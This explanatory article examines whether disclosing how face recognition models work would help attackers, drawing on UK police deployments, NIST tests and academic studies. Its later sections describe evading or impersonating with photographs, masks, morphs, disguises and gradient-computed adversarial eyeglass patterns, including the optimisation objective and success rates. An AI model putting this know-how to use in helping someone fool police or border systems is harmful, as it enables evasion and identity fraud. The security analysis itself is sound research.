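# Would revealing how a face recognition model works help people attack it?

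## How does a face recognition system work, and what could be revealed about it?

Face recognition software compares face images to estimate whether they show the same person. Border officials use it to match travellers to their passports, agencies use it to check people who apply for an online account, and police forces use it to look for wanted people in crowds. According to a briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using it live in public places by March 2026, and the government plans to extend it to the rest.

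People who encounter face recognition systems, and the journalists and campaigners who take up their cases, ask the public bodies that use the systems how they work. One security argument for refusing is that an attacker who knew how the model worked could design a mask or disguise to pass as someone else or to go unrecognised. Whether disclosure would help an attacker depends a good deal on what the body discloses, because "how the model works" can mean anything from the supplier's name to the millions of learned numbers inside the software.

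British public bodies are advised both to publish facts about their algorithms and to limit what attackers know. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) is the government's template for publishing these facts. It has fields for a tool's supplier, model version, architecture, performance and data, and the government has announced that central departments must use it. Bodies may leave out details that would let people game or attack a tool. But the accompanying guidance also calls obscurity "a weak cyber security defence", and says that if publishing the information in these fields endangers a tool, the tool very probably has weaknesses that need fixing anyway. The National Cyber Security Centre, however, lists "minimise an adversary's knowledge" in its *Principles for the security of machine learning*. A body can follow both pieces of advice only if it can tell which facts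 help an attacker, and for that it needs to know which part of the system each fact describes.

### One image through the system

Suppose a woman walks past a police camera. The software first finds her face in the video frame, a step called detection. It then usually rotates and scales the cropped face so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. This step, called alignment, removes differences that have nothing to do with who she is.

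The face recognition model, a trained neural network, converts the aligned image into a template, also called an embedding, which is a list of often several hundred numbers. During training, the developers adjust the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until photographs of the same person produce templates that are close together and photographs of different people produce templates that are far apart. The developers don't specify which features to measure, and the individual numbers in a template need not correspond to anything a person could name, such as the width of the nose.

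Next comes the comparison. The system sets the new template beside a stored one and computes a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in a space of several hundred dimensions:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when they are nearly at right angles. Suppliers may rescale the score, so it means little outside the system that generated it.

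The operator then sets a similarity threshold, and any score above it counts as a match. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the Metropolitan Police's record of its street operations in London, gives a threshold of 0.64 for every operation. Some forces have run a different product, made by Corsight, at a threshold of 55. We can't tell from these numbers alone which setting is stricter.

In most police uses, a person makes the final decision. Officers near the camera receive the alert and choose whether to approach, and in searches made after an incident, a member of Metropolitan Police staff reviews every suggested match. This check catches some errors but not others. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, and says officers spoke to six of the people involved, each for under five minutes.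 But officers subjected Shaun Thompson to a prolonged stop after the system wrongly identified him, and he took the force to the High Court in January 2026, as Computer Weekly's *Metropolitan Police needs effective constraints on live facial recognition use, court hears* reports.

The model is one of several components in a face recognition system. The FedID community's *Biometric Face Recognition* (2020), a primer for policymakers by American developers, evaluators and operators of identity systems, lists the sensor (often with a check that the face is live), the template software, the database, the comparison algorithm, the decision rules and the human adjudicator. It also cautions against inferring how a whole system performs from tests of the algorithm alone. The same caution applies to attacks, because the sensor or the human adjudicator may still catch someone who fools the model.

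### Two tasks and two errors

Verification checks whether a face matches a claimed identity, as at a passport gate or when a phone unlocks. Identification compares a face with many stored faces, such as those on a police watchlist or in the UK's Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records according to POST.

Either task can go wrong in two ways. A false match is when the system accepts two different people as the same person, and a false non-match is when it fails to connect two images of the same person. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so a reader can learn very little from one rate alone.

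Raising the match threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more people on the watchlist. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, reports a test of Corsight's software on video from five police operations in London and Cardiff in 2022. The crowds included 401 recruited volunteers, who walked past the cameras nearly 4,000 times in total. The testers measured recognition with the volunteers' photographs on a watchlist alongside about 180,000 police custody images, and measured false alerts with the volunteers' photographs removed. As the threshold rose from 45 to 63, the share of walks on which the software correctly recognised a listed volunteer fell from 93.8% to 83.1%, and the share on which it wrongly matched an unlisted volunteer to somebody in the custody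 images fell from 1.20% to zero.

### How a small error rate grows on a long watchlist

A false match rate describes a single comparison. A passer-by at a police camera undergoes thousands, one for each face on the list. Let f be the false match rate and N the number of faces on the watchlist, and suppose that the passer-by is not on it. The chance that one comparison correctly finds no match is 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent of one another, the chance that all N of them find no match is (1 − f)^N, and so

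chance of a false alert per passer-by = 1 − (1 − f)^N

When N × f is small, this is roughly N × f. Lawyers in the Thompson case said the Metropolitan Police regularly uses 16,000 to 17,000 images. If N is 16,000 and f is one in a million, a value chosen purely for illustration, then even this low error rate gives a false alert about 1.6% of the time, or for one passer-by in 63.

Real systems do much better than the illustration. At a threshold of 55, the National Physical Laboratory observed seven false alerts with its list of 180,000. From this it projected a rate of about 1 in 5,700 for a list of 18,000, again assuming that false alerts grow in proportion to the list. Dividing that rate by 18,000 gives an f of around one in a hundred million, though seven events are very few to base a rate on. The figures are lower still in live use. On 18 March 2026 the Metropolitan Police scanned an estimated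 31,360 faces on the High Road in Wood Green against a list of 17,338. The force recorded two false alerts, whereas the formula predicts about 540 with f at one in a million.

The assumption of independence is not quite true. Some faces resemble many others, and a person who resembles one face on the list is more likely than average to resemble a second. In the Corsight test, three volunteers accounted for all seven false alerts at threshold 55. Error rates can also differ between groups. At thresholds of 50 and below, the testers found statistically significant differences by ethnicity and gender, with Black women the most affected. So no single f applies to everybody. The product N × f is still an upper limit on the average chance of a false alert, because the probability that at least one of several things happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. But an individual's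 chance can be well above or below the average.

All of these figures measure errors that nobody was trying to cause, so the false match rate puts no limit on how often an attacker will succeed.

### Impersonation and evasion

An attacker may try to make the system mistake them for a particular other person (impersonation) or fail to recognise them at all (evasion). Impersonation is the main threat to passport gates and logins, which grant access when a face matches. Evasion is the main threat to watchlists, because a match with anyone on the list, even the wrong person, alerts the police.

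The type of attack depends more on what happens after a match than on how many faces the system searches. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) describes how the Traveler Verification Service at American airports compares a traveller's live photograph with a set of stored ones. This is technically identification, but a match lets the traveller through, so the attack to worry about is impersonation.

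In the general literature on attacking machine learning, an "evasion attack" is any altered input that makes a trained model give a wrong answer, which would include impersonation. Papers on face recognition often use "dodging" for the narrower kind of evasion, where a person avoids being recognised.

Evasion is, other things being equal, easier than impersonation. An impersonator has to bring his template close to one chosen point, whereas an evader only has to move his away from one, in any direction. Ordinary errors also help the evader. At threshold 55, the Corsight software missed listed volunteers on about 11% of their walks, and they had been told to walk normally and not look down at their phones. The National Physical Laboratory acknowledges that some people in a real crowd avoid showing their faces, but it left them out of its measurements, so its 89% recognition rate does not measure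 resistance to evasion. An attentive officer, where there is one, may well help against impersonation but offers little protection against evasion, because a missed face produces no alert to review.

### What the attacker knows

Security researchers also sort attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights. He can use the weights to calculate how each small change to an image would change the similarity score. He can then search for an adversarial pattern, which is a pattern computed to change the model's output, and either add it to a digital image or wear it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) also include the training data and design settings in white-box knowledge. They concede that this assumes a great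 deal of the attacker. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how well a system would withstand the worst possible adversary.

A black-box attack is designed without access to the model's internals. Sometimes the attacker can submit images and see the results, which researchers call query access. If he can't, he may design his pattern on a surrogate, a model he does have, and hope for transfer, meaning that the pattern also works on the target. Vassilev and colleagues describe a range of "gray-box" attacks between full knowledge of the internals and none, in which the attacker might know the architecture but not the weights.

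Some attacks don't require the attacker to have a model. In a presentation attack, a person shows the camera a fake face, such as a photograph, an image on a screen or a mask, and can do so without knowing anything about neural networks.

### The disclosure ladder

These distinctions make it possible to put the things a public body might reveal in a rough order, from the bare fact of use up to the model itself. Call it the disclosure ladder:

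1. that the body uses the system, where and why
2. the vendor and version
3. accuracy by demographic group, with the test conditions
4. the similarity threshold and operating rules
5. the architecture, preprocessing and training data
6. explanations of single matches
7. the ability to submit test images
8. the code and weights

British bodies have already published information from each of the first four rungs. The Metropolitan Police lists the place, date, purpose, watchlist size, threshold and alerts of each live face recognition operation. In December 2025 the government published a *Summary* (2025) of independent tests, which names the algorithm used to search the Police National Database as Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5.

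Accuracy figures (rung 3) are of little use without the threshold (rung 4). With a watchlist of 18,000, the National Physical Laboratory judged Corsight's software equitable at a threshold of 55 but not at 50, where the projected false alert rate for Black women was 0.267%. That exceeded 0.1%, the limit suggested in police guidance for most situations. Someone who had the test results but didn't know the threshold in use on their high street could not tell whether the software was judged equitable at that setting.

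Disclosures on rung 5 vary widely in detail. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* calls for at least the type of model, such as "convolutional neural network", and a description of the data in about two sentences. A layer-by-layer specification would also be on rung 5 but would reveal far more. The public body may not have one, since suppliers often don't share them.

An explanation of a single match (rung 6) might be the score and the two photographs, or a map of the parts of the face that most affected the score. The ability to submit test images (rung 7) is a form of access rather than a document, and the amount of access varies. Anyone who walks up to a passport gate can make one attempt, under observation, and learn whether it opens. A researcher with an account on a test server might submit thousands of images and see the exact scores. In *Information security and integrity*,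 the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) asks organisations that process face images to consider how easily an attacker could probe the model and reconstruct an image. This privacy risk exists even if nobody tries to fool the system.

Only rung 8 gives an attacker full white-box access. The weights matter more than the code at that rung, because the code alone describes an untrained network. Someone who has only the first four rungs is still a black-box attacker, though perhaps a better-prepared one.

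The items are ordered by how close they come to the model itself, not by measured danger. Access to one item doesn't always include access to those further from the model. A person can test images on a system without knowing who made it, and a criminal who obtained the weights might not know which threshold the police had set.

Stored templates and the workings of presentation attack detection do not belong on the ladder. Stored templates are data about the people enrolled in a system, and an organisation could explain its model completely without releasing any of them. Presentation attack detection, the part of a system that tries to tell a live face from a false one, is a separate defence, and a request for information about the recognition model need not cover it.

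## Do masks, photographs and disguises work without knowledge of the model?

Anyone with a photograph of another person's face can hold it up to a camera without knowing who made the face recognition software. The success rate of such attempts is the baseline for judging the effect of disclosure, since information about the model helps an attacker only if he does better with it than without it.

### Why a copy of a face matches

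Suppose a man at a passport gate holds up a sharp portrait of the passport's real owner. The model receives an image much like the one it would have received if she were standing there, so the template is close to hers and the similarity score is high. The model is correct that the two images show the same face. The error is in assuming that the face in the image belongs to the person at the gate.

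A mask works on the same principle as a picture but takes more effort. It has depth and can turn with the wearer's head, so it may pass checks that a flat picture would fail. A flexible mask can also change expression with the wearer, which a rigid one can't. For either kind, the attacker needs a good likeness of his target, and faces, unlike passwords, are on public view.

Making a model more accurate doesn't stop printed photographs from fooling it, and could even make the problem slightly worse. Developers train models to recognise a person in bad light, in an old photograph or through a cheap camera. A model that can do this may also recognise a person in a print, despite the print's flaws.

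### Photographs and masks against phones

Gonzalez and Moles (2022), in *Facial Recognition Research*, tested face unlocking for the security consultancy IOActive on five Android phones, made by Samsung, OnePlus, Vivo, Xiaomi and Nokia. The phones ran a 2019 version of Android and relied on an ordinary single-lens front camera. Five people enrolled their faces, and the testers then showed the phones copies of those faces: pictures on a screen, flat printed masks, and solid masks modelled on photographs.

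Every phone unlocked for a copy of at least one participant's face. Gonzalez and Moles graded the flat copies only by whether each phone unlocked reliably, occasionally or never, and they gave no separate results for the solid masks. They also had an advantage over most thieves, because they photographed willing participants in the same conditions as at enrolment.

The consultants then examined the face unlocking app on the OnePlus phone. The app first checked for a clear, front-facing face with open eyes. It then computed a score for whether the face was live, requested another for whether it matched the owner's, and unlocked the phone only if both were satisfactory. It also wrote messages to a log while it evaluated a face, and the consultants planned to use these to improve their chances in later attempts. IOActive explained in a blog post, *Biometric Hacking* (2022), that they hadn't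 used the log for the published results. The phones had therefore unlocked for people who knew nothing about the software. The analysis added a source of feedback on each attempt, which is closer to the test access on rung 7 of the disclosure ladder than to a description of the model.

Simple copies of a face had defeated other products before. According to the 2017 article *Would these hyper-realistic masks fool a facial recognition system?* in The Outline, a journalist used a video of himself to log in to the app of USAA, an American financial company, in 2015, and a photograph reportedly unlocked the Samsung Galaxy S8. Claims about better-defended phones are harder to assess. A Vietnamese firm announced in 2017 that it had beaten the iPhone X with a mask, but the security blog Secplicity cautioned that no other researchers had repeated or confirmed the test.

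### How well detectors spot a false face

Anil Jain, a biometrics researcher at Michigan State University, told The Outline that presentation attack detectors look at signs such as skin texture and movement. He thought a very realistic mask would probably fool some systems and not others. Passive detectors analyse whatever the camera records, while others provoke a response. Schuckers (2025), in slides on the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-1, gives the examples of shining random colours on the face and asking the person to smile at a particular moment.

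A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines two error rates for testing a detector. The attack presentation classification error rate, or miss rate, is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate, or false detection rate, is the share of genuine faces that it flags as attacks. As with the errors of the recognition model, lowering one rate raises the other. For somebody holding up a copy of a face,

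chance of success = miss rate × chance that the copy matches

If the copy is good, the chance of a match is close to 1, and the miss rate decides the outcome.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) last published an evaluation of these detectors in 2023. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on images of about 20,000 attacks, of nine types, and 21,000 genuine faces. All the algorithms checked for impersonation, and 27 had a separate function that checked for evasion. The table gives the lowest miss rate any algorithm achieved on still images while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine faces.

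| Attack | Best miss rate when looking for impersonation | Best miss rate when looking for evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen, edges visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| Photograph or screen, edges out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask over the whole head | 0% | 5% |
| Type 1 (NIST did not name it) | 7% | 13% |
| Type 4 (NIST did not name it) | 13% | 62% |

These are the best results for each attack, and Ngan and colleagues found notable detection ability in only a small share of the algorithms. The zero miss rate for silicone masks comes from only 207 images. Even if those images were independent, a detector with a true miss rate of 1.4% would have about a one in twenty chance of catching them all. The wide gap on type 4, where both functions were tested on the same 619 images, suggests that a detector's performance depends heavily on what its developer built it to find.

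An attacker can sometimes try again, which raises the chance of getting past a detector with a 7% miss rate. If five attempts were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. The true figure is likely to be lower, because a detector that has caught a mask once will probably catch it again. The detector also wrongly flags 1% of genuine faces, so gates that handled 50,000 travellers a day would send 500 honest ones to an officer.

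NIST tested only passive software, with no depth cameras or prompts to the user. It did not test injection attacks, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a false image into the software.

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested newer products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. Vendors announced the results for presentation attack detection, which covered six active and 12 passive systems, in March 2026. An active system from Identy.io missed no attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. None of the other 17 systems matched this, according to the company's press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). Paravision (2026) claims to have supplied the only passive system that met all the department's targets. The passive systems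 were tested on stored samples and the active ones with real users. Results varied widely, and the state of the art in detection is far worse than in face matching, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. A public body that buys an excellent recognition model can't assume that the detector supplied with it is equally good.

### Masks and face checks in real crimes

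In 2010 a young man wearing a mask that made him look elderly boarded an Air Canada flight from Hong Kong to Vancouver, according to a Canadian border agency alert that CNN obtained. The disguise deceived airline staff, but the case is not evidence of whether it would have deceived a machine.

Criminals have also got past automated face checks. *The Living Dead* (Wang, 2023), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists two men who created 76 fake accounts at a bank in 2019 and a 2020 prosecution over fake tax invoices made through a government website. Wang attributes neither crime to a mask. The evidence that masks can defeat machines comes mainly from tests, where the attackers have time, equipment and a cooperative target.

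### Look-alikes and blended photographs

A presentation attack detector does not help when the face at the camera is real, as when someone borrows a lookalike's passport and shows the gate his own live face. In Fox-IT's *Matty McMattface*, a 2017 guide, security consultants warned that people with similar features, including identical twins, might be able to log in as each other, although they thought sophisticated systems could tell many twins apart. NIST still treats twins as a separate problem. In *FATE*, Hanaoka (2025) lists a benchmark for distinguishing them alongside the ordinary verification benchmark.

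The false match rate understates this risk, because testers usually calculate it from pairs of people who weren't chosen for their resemblance. Suppose the rate is one in a million and a fraudster has access to 1,000 randomly selected stolen passports. By the same formula that applies to watchlists, the chance that he would match at least one of them is about one in 1,000. The chance is probably much higher if the passports all belong to men of his age and appearance. However, he has to find the right passport beforehand, because he can't try all 1,000 at the gate.

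The Department of Homeland Security also tested this problem by asking vendors to match selfies to identity documents. One vendor, Incode, reports that five systems met the department's goals, and cites press reports that few could do so under challenging impostor conditions. Another, Paravision, claims in *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* that it alone met every goal. Both companies are advertising their own products, but they agree that look-alikes are harder for the software than ordinary impostors.

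Morphing does not require the two people to look alike, although it helps. A morph is a photograph that blends two faces so that it resembles both. If one person obtains a passport with a morph as its photograph, the other may be able to travel on it. The geometry of templates explains how this can work. Let a and b be the templates of the two people, scaled to length 1, and let s be the similarity between them. If the morph's template m lay exactly halfway between the two, its direction would be that of a + b, and its similarity to each person would be

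s(m, a) = s(m, b) = (1 + s) / √(2 + 2s) = √((1 + s) / 2)

This is about 0.71 for two unrelated people, with s close to 0, and about 0.81 for two who resemble each other a little, with s at 0.3. Real morphs don't fall exactly halfway, and whether 0.71 counts as a match depends on the system and its threshold. But two people who would never match each other can both match the same photograph.

At the gate, the traveller's face is live and the authorities really issued the passport. The best place to stop a morph is therefore the application, either by taking the photograph under supervision or by examining the submitted one. *FATE MORPH*, NIST's continuing test of software that examines submitted photographs, was updated in January 2026. It ranks algorithms by the share of morphs they miss when they wrongly flag 0.3% of genuine photographs. At that rate, a million honest applications would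 produce 3,000 false detections.

### Disguises that hide a face

Evasion doesn't require a likeness of anyone. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, a study led from the Politecnico di Milano, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) first asked six product designers to imagine things a person could wear to avoid recognition, deliberately without discussing what the technology could do. The designers came up with 120 ideas. The researchers tested 50 of them on themselves and found that 19 worked. They eventually made seven disguises: three patterned face coverings, a pair of goggles, and a pair of glasses and two hats that gave off light.

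In the main experiment, 39 people walked towards a front-facing camera, as at a passport gate. Each walked once without a disguise and once in each of ten disguises, counting the glasses and hats separately when switched on and off. Open-source software compared the faces in each video with photographs of all 39 participants, and the researchers assigned the video to the person the software matched most often. They first ran the videos through older models and then, in January 2024, through three newer ones.

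The newer models recovered much of the lost accuracy. Among the 22 white participants, the best older setup recognised everyone without a disguise but only 18% of those wearing the most effective face covering. The best newer setup recognised 76% of those wearing the same covering. In both rounds the researchers picked the best combination of software for each disguise after seeing the results, whereas a real operator would have to choose one in advance.

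A larger database made the disguises effective again. When Petrelli and colleagues expanded the database from 39 people to 3,000 for one setup of one newer model, the model still recognised 95% of the white participants without a disguise. But its accuracy fell from 62% to 20% with the same face covering, and from 50% to 24% with the goggles. A partly hidden face may carry enough information to pick one person out of 39 but too little to pick one out of thousands. The results for other groups are less certain because the study had only nine brown and eight black participants, so one person's result changes a group's accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

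In a smaller trial with 14 people, the software also did much worse when the camera looked down from high in a hall or above a corridor door. However, the study used no commercial software or presentation attack detection. It also had no officer present, and an officer might well stop someone approaching a passport gate with a covered face.

The designers had no knowledge of the model, but the researchers chose which designs to develop by trying them on two open-source models. By comparing the successes with the failures, they also worked out which parts of the face mattered most, which the software's makers had not clearly disclosed. That amounts to test access, which may explain part of the success against the older models. The results on the newer models are better evidence about a system the attacker has never tried, because the researchers had not used those models to select the disguises.

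Other researchers had reported success in misleading models with make-up, projected faces and printed masks that carried patterns computed for that purpose. When Petrelli's team tried similar objects without computed patterns, most of the make-up failed, and so did the projected face and the mask. The team inferred that the published attacks had worked because of the patterns rather than the objects. It concluded that digital attacks work well but don't capture the complexity of live recognition, where people move and the light and camera angle change. But the team was comparing results from different experiments and did not put disguises with and without computed patterns through the same live test, so we can't tell how much of a computed pattern's advantage would remain in a corridor.

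A detector could in principle flag a disguise even when the recognition model fails. In the NIST test, the best algorithms caught every ordinary protective face mask while wrongly flagging 1% of uncovered faces. But those images showed cooperative people facing a fixed camera. On a high street, people wear scarves and sunglasses for innocent reasons, and the police can't tell from an alert about a covered face whether the person is on the watchlist.

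### Where knowledge of the model could help

An attacker with a good photograph or a realistic mask has little to gain from a description of the recognition model. His copy already matches, so he needs to know how the detector works and which copies it misses. Ngan and colleagues withheld some of this information when they reported NIST's test results. Although every attack in the test was already public, they named only those that several developers' software detected well, partly to discourage developers from tuning their products to specific attacks. A public body could likewise describe its recognition model in some detail and keep its detector's weaknesses secret.

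Look-alikes and morphs present a live face to the detector, so their success depends on the recognition model. A fraudster who could compute similarity scores might test several possible accomplices or blends and choose the one with the highest score. For that he would need test access or the model itself, which are rungs 7 and 8 of the ladder. The supplier's name or a table of accuracy figures wouldn't let him calculate a score, and the threshold would be of little use without one. He could also run the comparison on a different model, which would help to the extent that the two models give similar scores to the same pairs of faces.

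Disguises have the most room for improvement. The Milan team had to find designs by trial and error, and the best ones covered or distorted so much of the face that a guard would probably notice. With the model's weights, an attacker could instead compute an adversarial pattern for an ordinary pair of glasses.

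## What can an attacker do with full access to the model?

In laboratory tests, people wearing glasses with patterns calculated from a model's weights were almost never recognized as themselves and were often mistaken for someone else. But the camera conditions were favorable to them, there was no guard or presentation attack detector, and some of them had information that the weights alone would not provide.

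### How the weights replace guesswork

A face recognition model is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and calculus gives the effect of each operation on the next. During training, developers use this to calculate how the output would change if each weight changed slightly, and they adjust the weights accordingly. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use the same method to calculate how the similarity score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

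A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers. If d₁, d₂ and so on are small changes to these numbers, then

change in score ≈ g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ

where each g is the sensitivity of the score to one number. The full set of sensitivities is called the gradient. With the weights, an attacker can compute all of them in about the time the model takes to process a few images. Without the weights, the most direct method would be to alter the numbers one at a time and watch the score, if he could see a score at all.

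An attacker who has the gradient can choose changes that all push the score in the same direction, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. Suppose a pair of glasses covers n of the numbers that make up the image, all equally important, and each changes by the same small amount, up or down. A calculated pattern then moves the score in proportion to n, and a random one typically in proportion to √n. Frames that cover 6.5% of the image include about 9,800 numbers, so the calculated pattern would be roughly 100 times as effective. The real advantage is likely to be smaller, because neighbouring points on the frames can't vary independently, but the calculation shows why a small patterned area can have a large effect.

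The formula holds only for small changes, so the attacker takes a small step, recalculates the gradient and repeats. His aim can be written in a general form. Let I(p, c) be the image the camera records when he wears pattern p in conditions c, and let T(I) be the template the model produces from an image. The pattern may change only the part of the image that the glasses cover. If t is the target's template and o is the attacker's own, then

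impersonation: choose p to maximise the average over c of s(T(I(p, c)), t)

evasion: choose p to minimise the average over c of s(T(I(p, c)), o)

Attackers average over conditions because a pattern calculated for one photograph may fail on the next. The wearer turns his head, the light changes, and a printer reproduces colours inexactly. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) altered every pixel of a face digitally and fooled the model with an average change of only 1.7 units of colour intensity per pixel. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 units, which would have obscured such a small change. For their physical test, they therefore used stronger colours on a smaller area and looked for smooth patterns that worked on many photographs of the same wearer.

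### The 2016 eyeglass study

Unlike the systems described so far, the models in that study each had a fixed list of people and gave every person on it a probability of being the one in the photograph. The largest, built by other researchers, could tell 2,622 celebrities apart. The team trained two more so that it could test real wearers. One recognised ten people and the other 143, including three of the team. An evasion succeeded if the model ranked anyone else above the attacker, and an impersonation succeeded if it ranked the chosen target first.

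In the digital tests, Sharif and colleagues drew patterned frames onto photographs of 10 or 20 people per model. Every evasion attempt succeeded, as did every impersonation attempt on the two smaller models. On the largest model, 92% of impersonation attempts succeeded. The researchers suspected the rate was lower because that model recognized so many people that others sometimes lay between the attacker and his target.

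The three researchers then wore real glasses. They stood at a fixed distance from a camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The table gives the share of photographs on which each researcher succeeded. The last column counts only successes in which the model's probability for the target was above a threshold.

| Model | Wearer | Evasion | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
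|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | B | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | C | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Some wearers successfully impersonated people who looked obviously different from them. Wearer A, a 41-year-old white man, passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of his photographs. Wearer C could not evade the ten-person model with the standard frames and needed larger ones to reach an 80% success rate. He was the only person who wore glasses in that model's training photographs, and the researchers guessed that the model associated glasses with him.

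The thresholds were reasonable for such small models. On the ten-person model, the researchers chose a value that rejected every test photograph of an ordinary impostor and accepted 92% of the genuine ones. That threshold eliminated the weakest impersonation and nearly halved wearer A's success rate, but he would still have got through about half the time.

The team also attacked face detection, the step before recognition in which software finds a face in the picture. With full access to a popular open-source face detector, they digitally altered 20 photographs so that it found no face in 19 of them, and in all 20 when they added accessories such as a hat and a wig. They did not test this attack physically. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) cites a physical test of a similar idea, in which patterned T-shirts defeated YOLOv2, a general object detector,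 57% of the time. The detector is separate from the recognition model, so an organization could release the recognition model's weights without releasing the detector's.

### Patterns that resemble real glasses

Printed frames with strange colours might attract attention, and the 2016 method made little allowance for changes in lighting. In a second study, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) trained another neural network to generate patterns that would fool the recognition model and also resemble a large collection of real glasses. They attacked VGG, which had about 269 million weights, and OpenFace, which had under four million. They tested one version of each model that recognised ten people and another that recognised 143.

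As a control, they first edited photographs to add generated glasses that were not designed to deceive the models. These caused evasion in 3% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, and impersonation of a chosen person in about 1% or fewer. With calculated patterns, digital evasion always succeeded and digital impersonation succeeded in 88% to 100% of attempts. This comparison, which the Milan study lacked, shows that most of the effect came from the calculated patterns rather than the mere presence of glasses, at least in digital images.

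In the physical test, three researchers wore glasses to attack all four models and moved their heads up and down, left and right, and in a circle. On average, the models failed to recognise them in 97% of video frames. When they tried to impersonate someone, the models mistook them for the target in an average of 68% of frames, but this overstates the attack's success because the researchers picked a new target at random whenever an impersonation failed. They went through 22 targets to obtain 12 results. If the ten abandoned targets counted as complete failures, the average would be about 37%. A fraudster who only needs to pass as one of several employees can also switch targets, but one who has stolen a particular passport can't. In four of the 12 reported impersonations, no frame reached the researchers' threshold for a confident match.

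The new method still did much better than the 2016 method, which had success rates of 67% for evasion and 31% for impersonation on the same models and targets. The 2016 method had done much better in its own trial, where the wearers moved less, so its earlier results evidently depended a good deal on the conditions.

The researchers also allowed for changes in lighting in their calculation. When they varied the light between roughly that of a dim corridor and that of a bright shop, while the wearers kept still, evasion succeeded in 96% of frames and impersonation in 61%. One wearer's evasion rate fell from 88% to 40% when they left light out of the calculation, though the difference was only marginally significant. On the VGG models, turning the head 10 degrees away from the camera, vertically or sideways, roughly halved the odds of success.

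Sharif and colleagues also found that an evader may not need a pattern made for his own face. They calculated patterns from photographs of 100 people and selected the ten best. In a digital test, over 90% of the other people the models knew could evade recognition with at least one of the ten. The researchers selected and scored the ten on the same photographs, so the figure is somewhat too high. Even so, one skilled person with the weights might be able to supply glasses to many people who have neither.

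To test whether the patterns would look suspicious, the team showed 301 people online pictures of glasses and asked which designs were real. Participants thought 61% of the real designs were real, compared with 45% of the new patterns made for physical use and 34% of the equivalent patterns from the 2016 method. They saw flat pictures of glasses, not a person wearing them, so the results are weak evidence of what a border officer would notice.

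### Near-infrared cameras

Some phones and access control systems photograph faces in near-infrared light, which is invisible to people and lets the camera work in the dark. These images vary less with the surrounding light and contain no colour, so they might leave an attacker less to exploit. In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif (2023) tested this on six models. Their systems were closer to those in public use than the earlier ones, because they compared templates by the cosine formula. Each system matched an infrared image to the most similar person in a database of ordinary photographs, which held about 360 people in the largest versions.

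Attacks also succeeded against six face recognition models that use infrared images. Digital evasion always succeeded. Digital impersonation succeeded in 89% to 99% of attempts on five of the models and in 53% on the sixth, which its developers had trained to resist attacks of this kind. Three people then wore patterned glasses in a dark room, and the researchers took ten photographs of each attempt. Evasion succeeded in 98% of the photographs on average, and in 93% on the least vulnerable model. Impersonation succeeded in 78% on average across all six models, and in 37% on the resistant one.

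The impersonation attempts tended to succeed completely or fail badly. Of the 18 combinations of wearer, model and target, 12 worked in all ten photographs and two worked in none. The ten photographs of one attempt are therefore far from independent tests, and an average over three wearers in a single room is weak evidence of how often anyone else would succeed. Cohen and Sharif acknowledge that their results may not generalise to other attackers and settings.

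The attackers in the experiment also used the stored templates of the people in the database in their calculation, and the weights would not provide those. An attacker with only the weights could compute a substitute from another photograph of his target. The substitute would probably be close to the stored template, but the experiment did not test how much less often the attack would succeed with it.

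### Tests on newer models

Digital attacks still work when the attacker has full access to the model. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) reports a method that generates face images for such attacks. When the attacker had the model's architecture and weights, the method's success rates were mostly above 90% and never below 80%.

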